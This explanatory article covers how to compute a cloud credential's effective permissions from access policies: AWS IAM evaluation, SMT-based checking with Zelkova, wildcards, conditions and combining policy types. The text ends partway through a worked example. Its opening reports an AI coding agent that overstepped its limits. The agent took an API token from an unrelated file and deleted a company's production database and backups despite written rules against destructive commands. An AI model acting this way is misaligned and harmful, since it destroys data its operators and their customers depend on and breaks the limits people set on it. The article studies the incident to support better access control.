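# Computing the effective reach of a credential from cloud access policies

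## What a credential was issued for and what it can do

A cloud credential is a key, token or temporary session that lets its holder make requests to a cloud service as a particular identity. Before carrying out a request, the service checks whether that identity may perform the operation. Many services check against access policies, documents in which an administrator states what each identity may and may not do. The effective reach of a credential is the set of operations that would pass this check, and it usually includes more than the credential's intended task requires. Because policies follow a formal syntax, a program can compute this reach without sending any requests. Security teams use such computations to find access that nobody needs, and the computations have a further use now that AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, work with cloud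 credentials.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave the first public account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

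According to Crane, the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. This required an API token, a string that authenticates a program's requests, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that a company attaches to its services, but it also had authority over the rest of Railway's API, including an operation called `volumeDelete`. A single call, which took nine seconds, deleted the production volume and its backups. Railway's *Backups* page still lists the loss of backups when a volume is deleted among its caveats. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months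 old, and on the Saturday morning rental firms had no record of bookings for the customers at their counters.

Why the agent chose deletion is less certain than what it did. Crane asked the agent for its reasons afterwards and published the answer, but Futurism cautioned that an account based on the model's own diagnosis is not wholly reliable. Nobody disputes the call itself. Abdelwahab's post for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the same request and confirms that the agent took the token from the user's machine. Some later retellings misidentify the credential. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found an AWS key, but it was a Railway token. The difference matters below because an AWS key comes with policies that one can read.

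The data was recovered, as Crane announced in a message of 27 April that Tom's Hardware reproduced in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that his team had restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, whether or not a customer sets up any. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

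Railway then added a 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Deletions from the dashboard already had this delay, during which the customer could undo them, but until that week API deletions took effect at once. In *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer reported having deleted the wrong production volume earlier, on 13 April, and a Railway employee replied that `volumeDelete` was immediate and permanent. The new delay has confused at least one user. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw volumes still listed after deleting them, assumed the deletions had failed and kept repeating them.

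### Reading a single policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, publishes its access rules in detail, and its terms also work well for other providers. AWS checks requests with a service called Identity and Access Management (IAM). AWS's *Understanding how IAM works* defines a principal as a person or application that can request an action on a resource. An action is one kind of operation, such as `iam:CreatePolicy`, where `iam` is the service. A resource is the thing acted on, such as a storage bucket, a database or a user account.

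A credential is different from a principal, since one user can have two keys and anyone who holds either key makes requests as that user. In the PocketOS call, the token was the credential and the Railway account behind it was the principal. The action was `volumeDelete`, and the resource was the production volume, which the request identified by a code beginning `3d2c42fb`. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That guess did not affect the outcome, because Railway's API checked the token and the request and had no access to the agent's beliefs.

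A policy specifies which principal can perform which actions on which resources, and under what conditions, according to AWS's *Identity and Access Management*. In AWS, a policy is usually a JSON document, a structured text file, made up of statements. Each statement has an effect, either allow or deny, and lists the actions and resources it covers. It may also add conditions, such as requiring the request to come from the company's own network. A policy attached to a user doesn't name a principal, because that user is the principal.

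Most administrators use wildcards instead of listing every action by name. A wildcard is a pattern in which an asterisk stands for any run of characters. The pattern `iam:Get*` covers every IAM action whose name begins with "Get", and a lone `*` in the resource field covers every resource. A wildcard also covers actions and resources added after the policy was written. If the provider introduces a new IAM action whose name begins with "Get", the old policy allows it without any edit.

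When AWS checks a request against one policy, it denies the request by default. It allows the request only if an allow statement matches and no deny statement does. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* illustrates this rule with a policy of two statements. AllowGetList allows `iam:Get*` and `iam:List*` on all resources, and DenyReports denies `iam:*Report` on all resources.

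| Requested action | AllowGetList matches | DenyReports matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iam:GetUser` | yes | no | allowed |
| `iam:CreatePolicy` | no | no | denied by default |
| `iam:GetOrganizationsAccessReport` | yes | yes | denied by the statement |
| `iam:GenerateCredentialReport` | no | yes | denied by the statement |

A new allow statement can override only one of the two kinds of denial. It would permit `iam:CreatePolicy`, which is denied only by default. Allowing `iam:GenerateCredentialReport` in the same way would have no effect, because DenyReports would still match.

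In terms of sets, let each statement stand for all the pairs (action, resource) that it matches. If the allow statements of a policy *P* match the sets A₁, …, Aₘ and its deny statements match D₁, …, Dₙ, then *P* allows

E(P) = (A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₘ) \ (D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ),

that is, everything that at least one allow statement covers, minus everything that any deny statement covers. The order of the statements makes no difference. Conditions complicate the picture, since the same pair may pass from the office network and fail from elsewhere. For the purpose of measuring reach, the cautious convention is to count a pair as allowed if some possible circumstances would let it through. One identity also falls outside the formula. The root user of an AWS account, the identity that comes with the account itself, starts with full access where everyone else starts with none, as AWS notes.

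When both sides of the subtraction contain wildcards, the set can be far too large to write out. Policy analysis software can instead translate the statements into a logical formula and pass it to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula over strings, numbers and bits can be made true.

### Intended, used, granted and effective permissions

Discussions of "excess access" conflate four sets of action-resource pairs that can differ widely for one credential. Suppose a company creates a credential for a nightly job that writes backups to one storage bucket. The administrator, in a hurry, attaches a policy that allows every storage action on every bucket. A separate organisation-wide policy prohibits deleting any bucket.

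The intended use is what the administrator issued the credential for, here writing files to that one bucket. The used permissions are the pairs that appear in the logs, perhaps writing files and listing the bucket's contents over the past three months. The granted permissions are everything that some allow statement gives the identity, here every storage action on every bucket. The effective permissions are the pairs that remain allowed after all applicable policies are taken into account, here all the granted permissions except deleting a bucket.

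Effective permissions are always a subset of granted permissions, because deny statements and limiting policies can only remove permissions. In AWS, a policy attached to either the identity or the resource can allow an action. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, the permissions granted within one account are the union of the two, so reading only the identity's policy can miss access. AWS adds that any limiting organisation-wide policy, or session policy attached to a temporary credential, that applies to a request must also allow it, or the request fails.

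If the provider's enforcement worked, every request that succeeded was within the effective permissions at that moment. The intended use has no such guaranteed relation to the other three sets. When a job needs a permission that the credential lacks, the job breaks and somebody notices within a day. Permissions beyond the intended use don't cause failures, so nobody has a reason to look for them.

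PocketOS was in the second position. Its token was intended for a handful of domain operations, but the token's effective permissions covered the whole API. If Crane's team had used the token only as planned, a log of used permissions would have shown only domain changes until the afternoon of 24 April. A review of past use can find permissions that nobody has used, but it can't guarantee that a new holder, such as the agent, will use the token the same way.

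The agent also had written safety rules, which Crane reports were in both his project rules and Cursor's system prompt, the standing text placed before the user's requests. The agent itself quoted a rule against destructive commands that the user had not asked for. These rules belong with the credential's intended use because they describe what its holder ought to do, and Railway's API never received them. Crane likewise calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing" and asks for enforcement in the token system and at the API. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, a company that sells access-control products, also described the incident as an access control failure in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. He has a commercial interest in that reading, but it agrees with both first-hand accounts about what failed to stop the call.

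### Direct and extended reach

The direct reach of a credential is the set of effective permissions of the identity that the credential represents. If credential *c* represents identity *p*, and E(*p*) is the set of action-resource pairs left to *p* after all policies have been combined, then

direct reach(c) = E(p).

If the credential carries its own restriction, such as a session policy, that restriction counts among the policies.

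Often an identity can come to act as another one. AWS has roles, identities that other principals can take on for a limited time, and a policy may allow a modest user to take on a powerful role. A program with permission to read a storage bucket may find in it a file that contains someone else's key. To account for such steps, start with the set {*p*} and add every identity that *p* can come to act as. Then add every identity that those can come to act as, and continue until nothing new turns up. Call the result S(*c*). The extended reach is the union of what all these identities may do:

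extended reach(c) = ⋃ E(q), taken over every identity q in S(c).

Since *p* is itself in S(*c*), the extended reach always contains the direct reach. The two are equal when *p* can become nobody else.

The PocketOS deletion was in the direct reach of the Railway token, one call away. It was in the extended reach of whatever access the agent was supposed to use for its staging task, because the agent read a file on the developer's machine, obtained the token, and from then on made requests as a different identity. No Railway setting controlled whether the agent could read that file. Even a careful review of only the permissions meant for staging would have missed this path.

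### The reach of the Railway token

An analyst can trace an AWS key to its policies and check whether their statements allow `volumeDelete` or its equivalent. Railway's token had no such policy document. Abdelwahab lists account, workspace and project tokens, as well as OAuth, which lets a user grant an outside application chosen access through a login procedure. Crane therefore overstated the problem when he wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that each was "effectively root". The PocketOS token was an account token, the broadest type. Abdelwahab concedes that the right scope existed but that the token creation process did not make it obvious which one to pick.

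Crane's complaint is better supported by what each token level restricts. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token can perform any API action that its owner may perform, across all the owner's resources and workspaces. A workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one environment in one project. The documentation describes no way to limit any of these tokens to particular operations. Railway's *Access groups* tells customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access to the workspace. OAuth comes closer to a policy, since Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* offers viewer, member and admin levels on selected workspaces, but none of these levels limits a credential to managing custom domains.

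Railway now advises customers to choose the narrowest token that is sufficient for the task. For the domain work, that would have been a project token. If that token had been for staging, the deletion would have failed. But if the domains belonged to the production environment, which is the one a company's customers usually use, the token would have covered production, and the documented limits would not have blocked `volumeDelete`.

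Someone could still have worked out the reach of the PocketOS token by hand, but only if they knew which type of token it was. Railway's API can list all its operations, and an account token permits every operation open to its owner, so the token could perform any of those operations on anything in the account. Crane did not know the token's type, and its original purpose suggested a far smaller reach.

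Knowing a credential's reach before an agent acts does not establish the worst that a single action can do. If someone had computed the reach on 23 April and found the pair (`volumeDelete`, production volume) in the result, they would have known that the call could succeed, but not that the backups would vanish with the volume or that rental firms would be unable to find their bookings the next morning. When Railway introduced the 48-hour delay a few days later, the same call became far less dangerous, although the credential's reach still included the pair.

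## How one policy becomes a formula a solver can check

An analyst could work out the reach of the Railway token by hand, but an AWS policy with wildcards, deny statements and conditions is harder to analyze. People often check such a policy by trying some requests against it or by searching its text for dangerous patterns, and both methods can miss access that the policy allows.

### Trying requests and searching for wildcards

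AWS has a policy simulator that shows whether policies would allow a given request, but it checks only the requests that somebody thinks to enter. Nobody can enter them all, because a request includes free text such as a file name. Ten lowercase letters alone make about 141 trillion possible names, and a program that tried a million a second would need more than four years to test them for one user and one action. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano et al., 2018) reports that some AWS customers tried to enumerate every request and quickly found it intractable. The paper describes Zelkova, an AWS service that translates policies into logical formulas.

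Text search is fast, but it can flag a private bucket as public and can miss a public one. Amazon Science's *Custom policy checks help democratize automated reasoning* gives an example of a storage bucket policy whose allow statement has an asterisk in the principal field, which on its own would let anyone upload files. A second statement denies every action to everybody outside account 123456789012. A search for the asterisk would flag the bucket as public, although the deny statement closes it to outsiders. AWS describes a case that the same search can miss, in which an administrator tries to keep one principal out of a bucket by writing an allow statement that covers everyone except that principal. This statement needs no asterisk in its principal field, but it opens the bucket to almost everybody, including anonymous users.

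### What an SMT solver does

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables can only be true or false and looks for values that make the whole formula true. An SMT solver extends this to formulas that also contain numbers, strings or bits, applying rules such as those of arithmetic or strings. If suitable values exist, the solver can return them as an example. If it proves that none exist, it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. It proves this by logical elimination, which can rule out infinitely many values at once.

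Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, who built a policy checker for the software company Stedi, explain the terms "satisfiable", "contradiction" and "valid" with two variables in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (2023). In their formulas, ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ ¬x₂ is satisfiable because it is true when x₁ is true and x₂ is false. The formula x₁ ∧ ¬x₁ is a contradiction because no values make it true. Its negation, ¬(x₁ ∧ ¬x₁), is valid, meaning it is true for all values.

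A formula is valid exactly when its negation is a contradiction. So to prove that a property holds for every request, an analyst gives the solver its negation and has it search for a counterexample.

AWS illustrates the procedure with the claim x + y > x − y. A solver can refute it with x = 5 and y = −1, since 4 is not greater than 6. If the analyst adds the assumption that y is positive, the solver proves that the claim always holds. A solver can also check claims about text. For example, the claim that appending a string *b* to a string *a* always produces a longer string fails when *b* is empty.

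### A policy as a formula

Zelkova represents a request by three string variables, *p* for the principal, *a* for the action and *r* for the resource, along with further variables for circumstances such as the network address. For each policy it builds a formula that is true for the requests that the policy allows and false for all others. If A₁, …, Aₘ are now the formulas of the allow statements and D₁, …, Dₙ those of the deny statements, the policy becomes

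P = (A₁ ∨ … ∨ Aₘ) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ … ∨ Dₙ).

This formula is the set subtraction from the previous section, written with "or" for union and "and not" for subtraction. If a request matches no allow statement, the first bracket is false, so the request is denied by default.

Each statement is in turn a conjunction of four parts:

S = (*p* is one of the listed principals) ∧ (*a* is one of the listed actions) ∧ (*r* is one of the listed resources) ∧ (all the conditions hold).

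Within a field, a match with any one listed value is enough, but a request has to satisfy all four parts together. A condition consists of a key, which is a named fact about the request, an operator such as equality, and one or more values. For an ordinary operator the formula is

C = (the request contains key *k*) ∧ (op(*k*, v₁) ∨ … ∨ op(*k*, vⱼ)).

The first half of this formula matters for the message queue example below.

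### The exam and its answers

Backes and colleagues demonstrate the encoding with a storage bucket called `cs240`, where a university course keeps an exam and its answer sheet. Policy X lets students read the exam and teaching assistants (`tas`) read both files. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the bucket, except that students may not read the answers. The formulas below omit the action because it is `getObject`, the operation for reading a file, in every statement. In them, *exam* stands for the file `cs240/Exam.pdf` and *answers* for `cs240/Answer.pdf`.

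```
Policy X = X0 ∨ X1, where
  X0 = (r = exam) ∧ (p = students)
  X1 = (r = exam ∨ r = answers) ∧ (p = tas)

Policy Y = Y0 ∧ ¬Y1, where
  Y0 = (r matches cs240/*)
  Y1 = (r = answers) ∧ (p = students)
```

Y allows everything that X allows exactly when the implication X ⇒ Y is valid, meaning that no request satisfies X ∧ ¬Y. Any request that X allows reads a file in `cs240`, so it satisfies Y0. Y could then deny it only if it also satisfied Y1, which requires a student reading the answers. But X0 limits students to the exam, and X1 applies only to teaching assistants, so no request satisfies X ∧ ¬Y and the implication is valid.

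The reverse implication, Y ⇒ X, fails. A solver can find many requests that satisfy Y ∧ ¬X, such as a student's request to read a class roster stored in the same bucket.

| Principal and file | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| student, `Exam.pdf` | allows | allows |
| student, `Answer.pdf` | denies | denies |
| teaching assistant, `Answer.pdf` | allows | allows |
| student, `ClassRoster.pdf` | denies | allows |
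| stranger, `Answer.pdf` | denies | allows |

X and Y differ only in the last two rows. Someone who tested only the three requests the course staff had in mind would find the policies identical, although Y lets anyone on the internet read the answers.

Checking the implication in both directions gives a complete comparison. If both implications hold, the policies are equivalent. If only X ⇒ Y holds, as here, X is strictly less permissive than Y. If only Y ⇒ X holds, X is strictly more permissive. If neither holds, each policy allows something that the other doesn't, and Zelkova reports them as incomparable.

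### Writing a limit as another policy

The comparison also lets an administrator write a security requirement as a policy, without learning a second language. Suppose the university wants people to read files only from its private network, which AWS identifies as `vpc-111bbb222`. The administrator writes a policy L with two allow statements. One allows `getObject` to anyone whose request comes from that network. The other allows all other actions from anywhere, because the requirement covers only reading files.

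Zelkova then checks whether the bucket's policy implies L. If the check fails, some request satisfies the policy but not L. That request must be a `getObject` from outside the network, because L allows every other request. The check therefore fails exactly when the policy allows the access that the administrator wanted to rule out. Policies X and Y both fail because neither contains a condition on the network.

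A limit can also set the minimum a policy must allow. If L lists requests that must succeed, the check is L ⇒ P, and a counterexample is a required request that the policy does not allow. Amazon GuardDuty, AWS's threat detection service, uses Zelkova this way to confirm that a new customer's policy grants the permissions GuardDuty needs.

We can check the implication in both directions for the nightly backup job from the previous section. Let I be a policy that allows only the job's intended use, writing files to one bucket, and let P be the broad policy the administrator attached. I ⇒ P holds, so P is sufficient for the job. The converse, P ⇒ I, fails, and every counterexample is an operation the credential's holder could perform beyond the intended use, such as deleting files from another bucket.

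AWS explains that Zelkova checks for public access by testing whether a customer's policy is at least as permissive as a special policy that lets anonymous users into a storage resource. An edited policy is naturally compared with its previous version. A solver looks for requests that satisfy P_new ∧ ¬P_old, which are the requests that only the new version allows. Amazon Science describes a developer who restricts an upload policy to one account but in the same edit adds permission to delete the bucket. The new policy admits far fewer people than the old one, but it fails the check because it allows deletion, which the old one did not.

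Customers have been able to run this comparison themselves since AWS announced it at its 2023 re:Invent conference. The 2018 version of Zelkova returned only a verdict, and its developers listed producing a concrete example request as future work. When the newer check fails, it runs more queries to find the policy statement responsible.

### Wildcards

In the exam policies, `cs240/*` is a pattern rather than a file name, so the formula can't just test whether two strings are equal. For patterns with at most two asterisks, Zelkova uses three string operations, which test whether one string is a prefix of another, a suffix of it, or contained in it. The pattern `cs2*/*Exam` becomes the requirement that the name begins with `cs2`, contains a slash and ends with `Exam`.

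The fixed pieces of a pattern must not overlap in the string. A string matches `ab*bc` if it begins with `ab`, ends with `bc`, and is not `abc`. Zelkova adds the last condition because `abc` meets the first two by using its single `b` twice.

In an allow statement, an error of this kind would make the analysis report access to `abc` that does not exist, which is a false alarm. In a deny statement, it would make the analysis treat `abc` as blocked when AWS would allow the request, so the analysis would miss real access and no longer be sound.

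With more asterisks, checking how a string begins, what it contains and how it ends doesn't capture the order of the pieces. For example, `acbd` begins with `a`, contains `b` and `c`, and ends with `d`, but it doesn't match `a*b*c*d` because the `c` comes before the `b`. For such patterns, and for any that contain a question mark (which stands for exactly one character), Zelkova uses regular expressions, a more general notation for sets of strings. In a regular expression, a dot stands for any character and an asterisk for any number of repetitions of whatever precedes it, so `cs???/Exam*` becomes `cs.../Exam.*`.

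Some operators are case-sensitive and others aren't, and one policy may apply both kinds to the same key. Zelkova writes the case-insensitive comparison as a regular expression that accepts either form of each letter, so the pattern for "uploads" begins `[uU][pP]`. It doesn't convert everything to lowercase because the case-sensitive comparison would then ignore case too.

### Network addresses

Many policies allow requests only from certain network addresses. An IPv4 address, such as 11.22.33.44, is 32 bits that people write as four numbers. The notation 11.22.33.0/24 stands for the 256 addresses that share its first 24 bits, and 11.22.0.0/16 stands for the 65,536 that share its first 16.

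Zelkova treats the address as a vector of bits and sets the irrelevant ones to zero before comparing. It does this with a mask, a second string of bits with ones in the positions that matter, and with the operation `&`, which keeps a bit only where the mask has a one. In hexadecimal notation, where two digits represent eight bits, the two ranges become

```
C0:  ipExists ∧ (ip & 0xFFFFFF00) = 0x0B162100
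C1:  ipExists ∧ (ip & 0xFFFF0000) = 0x0B160000
```

The hexadecimal bytes 0B, 16 and 21 are 11, 22 and 33 in decimal. The implication C0 ⇒ C1 is valid because any address whose first 24 bits match 11.22.33 also has first 16 bits that match 11.22. The reverse implication is not valid, since 11.22.99.5 satisfies C1 but not C0.

A policy that restricts access to a list of IP ranges can still admit much of the internet. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes the threshold AWS uses in its public-access check. The check sets aside access that the policy limits to trusted parties, such as a particular account. It then counts the policy as public if the remaining access allows requests from more than 2²⁴ addresses (about 16.8 million), the size of the largest block that a single organisation owns.

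The example policy allows access by a user named Alice from 14.0.0.0/7 and a user named Bob from 20.0.0.0/7, but denies access from 14.0.0.0/8. The names don't make the access trusted, because AWS doesn't assign them as it does account numbers. The analysis divides the addresses mentioned in the policy into blocks, where the policy treats all addresses in a block alike, and tests one address from each block. The deny statement removes half of Alice's range, leaving 2²⁴ addresses. Bob's range adds 2²⁵, for a total of about 50 million, so the policy is public.

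### Conditions on information that may be missing

Some keys are optional, and a request may arrive without them. The ordinary condition formula above then fails, because it requires the key to be present. AWS also has operators that impose a requirement only if the key is there. The operator `StringEqualsIfExists`, for instance, becomes an implication,

(the key exists) ⇒ (the key has the listed value),

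and an implication is true whenever its first part is false. A request without the key passes.

Backes and colleagues show how this can open a message queue, where programs leave messages for one another. The owner wants only one source, `mytopic`, to send messages. They compare two versions of the policy, which both allow any principal to use `sendMessage` on the condition that the key `aws:sourceArn`, which identifies the source, equals `mytopic`. One version uses the operator `ArnEquals`, and the other adds the prefix `ForAllValues:` to it.

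| Source named in the request | `ArnEquals` | `ForAllValues:ArnEquals` |
|---|---|---|
| `mytopic` | allows | allows |
| a different source | denies | denies |
| none | denies | allows |

The prefix makes the policy looser, although it seems to require that all values match. If a request has no source, there are no values to fail the test, so anyone can send messages to the queue by leaving the source out. Both versions contain the same asterisk and the same restriction to `mytopic`, so a text search for these can't tell them apart. Even a careful tester might miss the difference by trying only the right source and a wrong one, which give the expected results in both versions. Zelkova's built-in check marks the queue without the prefix as closed to the world and the one with it as open, because "the source exists" is a variable in the formula and the solver covers the case in which it is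 false.

A tool that ignored conditions would report both queues as open, which is a false alarm for the first but errs on the side of caution. Ignoring the condition on a deny statement could instead hide real access, because a denial that applies only sometimes would appear to apply always. Jeon and colleagues left conditions out of their checker for Stedi and planned to add them later.

### How hard the problem is and how long it takes

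Comparing policies is PSPACE-complete when their patterns contain `*` and `?`. This means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, however long the program takes. No known algorithm solves such problems quickly in every case, so although an answer always exists, a solver isn't guaranteed to find it within a given time limit.

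Solvers can fail even on small inputs. In 2018, two general-purpose solvers, Z3 and CVC4, could not determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. A person can see that none does, since the first pattern only adds the requirement that a `b` directly follow the `a`. For such cases, the Zelkova team wrote Z3Automata, an extension of Z3 that converts regular expressions into finite automata, simple machines that process a string one character at a time. Zelkova ran all three solvers in parallel and used the first answer.

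Z3Automata, the specialist solver, was rarely the fastest. In a million checks for which a satisfying request existed, Z3 was fastest 959,543 times, CVC4 39,932 times and Z3Automata 525 times, though Z3Automata's wins were often on problems that the other two would never have finished. It was never the fastest in another million checks that had no satisfying request. Backes and colleagues explain that the simple string constraints in those checks already contradicted one another, so the solvers never needed the complicated ones.

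If every solver runs out of time, or the policy contains a construct that Zelkova can't handle, the result is "unknown". Treating "unknown" as "no access" would be unsound, so AWS's public-access check treats a timeout as if the policy were public. A slower solver could therefore lock people out of a bucket whose policy nobody has changed, so AWS has kept CVC4 running alongside its successor, cvc5.

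The 2018 paper reports that Zelkova answered 99% of a million random questions within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policies and build the formulas. D'Antoni and colleagues later ran the public-access check on 700,000 policies that contain network addresses, with a three-second limit. The average time was 8 milliseconds. Seven policies timed out under one way of encoding the address count and thirteen under another. By then the team had replaced Z3Automata with a solver called NFA2SAT, which was fastest on 15% of the policies under the encoding it supports. Z3, which had finished first about 96% of the time in 2018, was fastest on only 0.1%. The two tests show the value of running several solvers, but they can't be used to rank them because they used different questions.

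Jeon and colleagues rebuilt part of the method with Z3 alone, which provides an outside comparison. On 1,000 generated policies, half the checks took less than 58 milliseconds and 90% took less than about 265. The slowest took 12.6 seconds, and they had seen other cases take a minute or more. Their encoding, which turns every wildcard into a regular expression, is simpler than Zelkova's but, as they acknowledge, slower.

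The volume has grown much more than the time per question. In 2018 other services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. By 2022 AWS counted about a billion solver queries a day for access policies. One analysis can involve many queries, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* reports more than a billion uses a day for all of AWS's solver work, including the verification of code and hardware. According to Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, cvc5 alone now handles about a billion calls a day across several applications.

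### The dispute over formal proof

Kaushik (2022) helped build a simplified version of Zelkova from the 2018 paper. In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, he called Zelkova's formal guarantees "likely unnecessary for the problem space". He still encouraged his audience to adopt such tools, while staying realistic about what the proofs add.

AWS's own measurements partly support him. If simple string constraints are enough to settle every check that ends without a counterexample, a less powerful method might settle many of them too. In the 2024 test, about 71% of the policies were trivial and didn't need a race between solvers. Developers could also add a rule to a text checker to flag the `ForAllValues:` prefix in an allow statement, now that somebody has identified the problem.

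But someone has to identify each trap first, and the policy language has many places for one. At the same conference, Jones and Gupta counted over 13,000 distinct permissions in AWS and at least seven ways to approve or deny an action. Their tool, IAMSpy, uses an SMT solver to prove whether a given identity can perform an action on a given resource. Stedi wanted proof so it could assure customers that its employees could never reach their data, which no number of failed test requests can establish. Bridgewater, an investment firm, described a more practical benefit in a testimonial for AWS, saying that its experts can write down a requirement once and have Zelkova apply it to every policy. That benefit comes from automation as much as from proof.

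An analyst can show that a credential can delete a storage volume by finding one allowed request, which a simulator can confirm. fwd:cloudsec's *Trust Issues* (2025) proposes simulation for such concrete questions, including who can access a particular bucket. Showing that a credential can never delete any volume requires an analysis that covers every request. This kind of proof matters more when an AI agent holds the credential, because nobody can list in advance the requests it will try. The PocketOS token was for managing domains, so a tester who sampled requests with that purpose in mind probably wouldn't have included `volumeDelete`.

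Kaushik's other objection is harder to answer. He points out that a verification is only as strong as its specification, and argues that comparing policies by permissiveness makes broad specifications difficult to write. The exam example supports him. If the course staff had checked only that students can't read the answers, policy Y would have passed, with a valid proof, even though strangers could download the answer sheet. The network limit L is also awkward to write. If an administrator left out its second statement, which allows all unrelated actions, every policy that lets anyone upload a file would fail the check.

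The proof is about the formula, so someone must also check that the formula matches what AWS does when a request arrives. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, tested this for a larger model that combines policies of different types. They generated about 1,500 cases, and the model's decisions matched those of the software that authorises real requests in every case. The tests concentrated on how the policies combine, and for the encoding of a single policy the researchers relied on Zelkova's earlier testing and its more than seven years in production.

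## How several policies combine into effective permissions

Whether AWS allows a request usually depends on more than one policy. An administrator may have attached one policy to the role that makes the request and another to the storage bucket it needs to access, while the company's security team has attached a third to the whole account. A solver can analyze each policy separately, but a credential's effective permissions depend on how AWS combines them.

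### Policies that grant and policies that limit

AWS now has nine types of policy. Some can grant permissions, and others can only limit them. Six types matter most for a credential's reach.

| Policy type | Where it is attached | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| identity-based policy | a user, group or role | grants permissions to that identity |
| resource-based policy | a resource, such as a bucket | grants access to the principals it names |
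| permissions boundary | a user or role | limits that identity |
| session policy | one temporary session | limits that session |
| service control policy (SCP) | an account, a group of accounts or the whole organisation | limits the principals in those accounts |
| resource control policy (RCP) | an account, a group of accounts or the whole organisation | limits access to the resources in those accounts |

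Of the other three, access control lists and resource shares open resources to other accounts, and endpoint policies limit traffic through a private network connection.

Limiting policies are easy to misread because they contain allow statements too. An allow statement in a permissions boundary means only that some other policy may grant the action. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user named Shirley has a boundary that allows every action in the storage, monitoring and virtual machine services. Her only identity-based policy allows `iam:CreateUser`. Shirley can do nothing, because the boundary doesn't allow that action and no policy grants her any of the actions it does allow.

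SCPs and RCPs belong to AWS Organizations, a service for managing many accounts together. It arranges accounts in a tree, with the root at the top and organisational units (groups of accounts) in between. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, an account has only the permissions that every level above it permits. AWS starts each level with a policy called FullAWSAccess, which permits everything, and administrators usually add deny statements to it or replace it with a shorter list. If they remove it without replacing it, every request from the accounts below fails.

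An SCP limits what an organisation's own users and roles can do, wherever the resource is, while an RCP limits access to the organisation's own resources, whoever makes the request. For example, if the policy on a bucket in account A admits users from another company's account, an RCP on account A affects those users but an SCP on account A does not.

Neither SCPs nor RCPs apply to the management account, from which a company runs its organisation, so SCPs don't restrict the users and roles there and RCPs don't protect the resources there. Neither restricts service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act for a customer. AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)* lists only 25 services that support RCPs. The list doesn't include EC2, the service for virtual machines and their disks, so a company would need an SCP or a narrower grant to protect its disks from deletion.

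### The rule within one account

When the principal and the resource belong to the same account, AWS first checks every applicable policy for a deny statement that matches the request, and refuses the request if it finds one. Otherwise, it checks that the RCPs and SCPs allow the action, then looks for a grant in the resource-based and identity-based policies. Finally, it checks the permissions boundary and the session policy, if there are any.

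We can write this in the set notation used earlier for a single policy. Let I and R be the action-resource pairs that the allow statements of the identity-based and resource-based policies cover. Let B, S and O be the pairs that the boundary, the session policy and the organisation's policies allow, where a missing policy counts as allowing everything. Let D be all the pairs that any deny statement covers, in any of these policies. To a first approximation, the effective permissions are

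E = ((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O) \ D.

The symbol ∩ keeps only the pairs that both sets contain.

Under this formula, if an analyst misses an SCP, a boundary or a session policy, the computed reach is too large, which causes a false alarm but hides no real access. If the analyst misses a resource-based policy that grants access, the computed reach can be too small, and the analysis is no longer sound.

The limiting policies can be hard to see from inside an account. Viewing an SCP or RCP takes extra permissions, so AWS advises users to ask their organisation's administrator whether one is blocking a request. An analyst without those permissions can still compute a safe overestimate of the credential's reach, but needs the policy of every resource in the account, since any of those policies might name the role in question.

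### A worked example

Suppose a company has an AI agent that summarises its sales. The agent's credential is a temporary session of a role called `report-agent`, and the role is meant to read one table, `sales-reports`, in DynamoDB, AWS's database service. The administrator who wrote the role's policy used a wildcard. The policy allows two actions, `GetItem`, which reads an entry, and `DeleteTable`, which deletes a whole table, on every table whose name matches `sales-*`. Three tables match, so the role's policy grants

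I = {GetItem, DeleteTable} × {sales-reports, sales-archive, sales-orders},

which is 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.

The company also has an organisation-wide policy that denies deleting `sales-orders`, which leaves 5 pairs. When the company's software starts the agent's session, it attaches a session policy that allows only `GetItem` on `sales-*`. This removes the two remaining deletions and leaves 3 pairs.

| Action and table | Role's policy | With the organisation's policy | With the session policy as well | Intended use |
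|---|---|---|---|---|
| `GetItem`, `sales-reports` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `GetItem`, `sales-archive` | yes | yes | yes | no |
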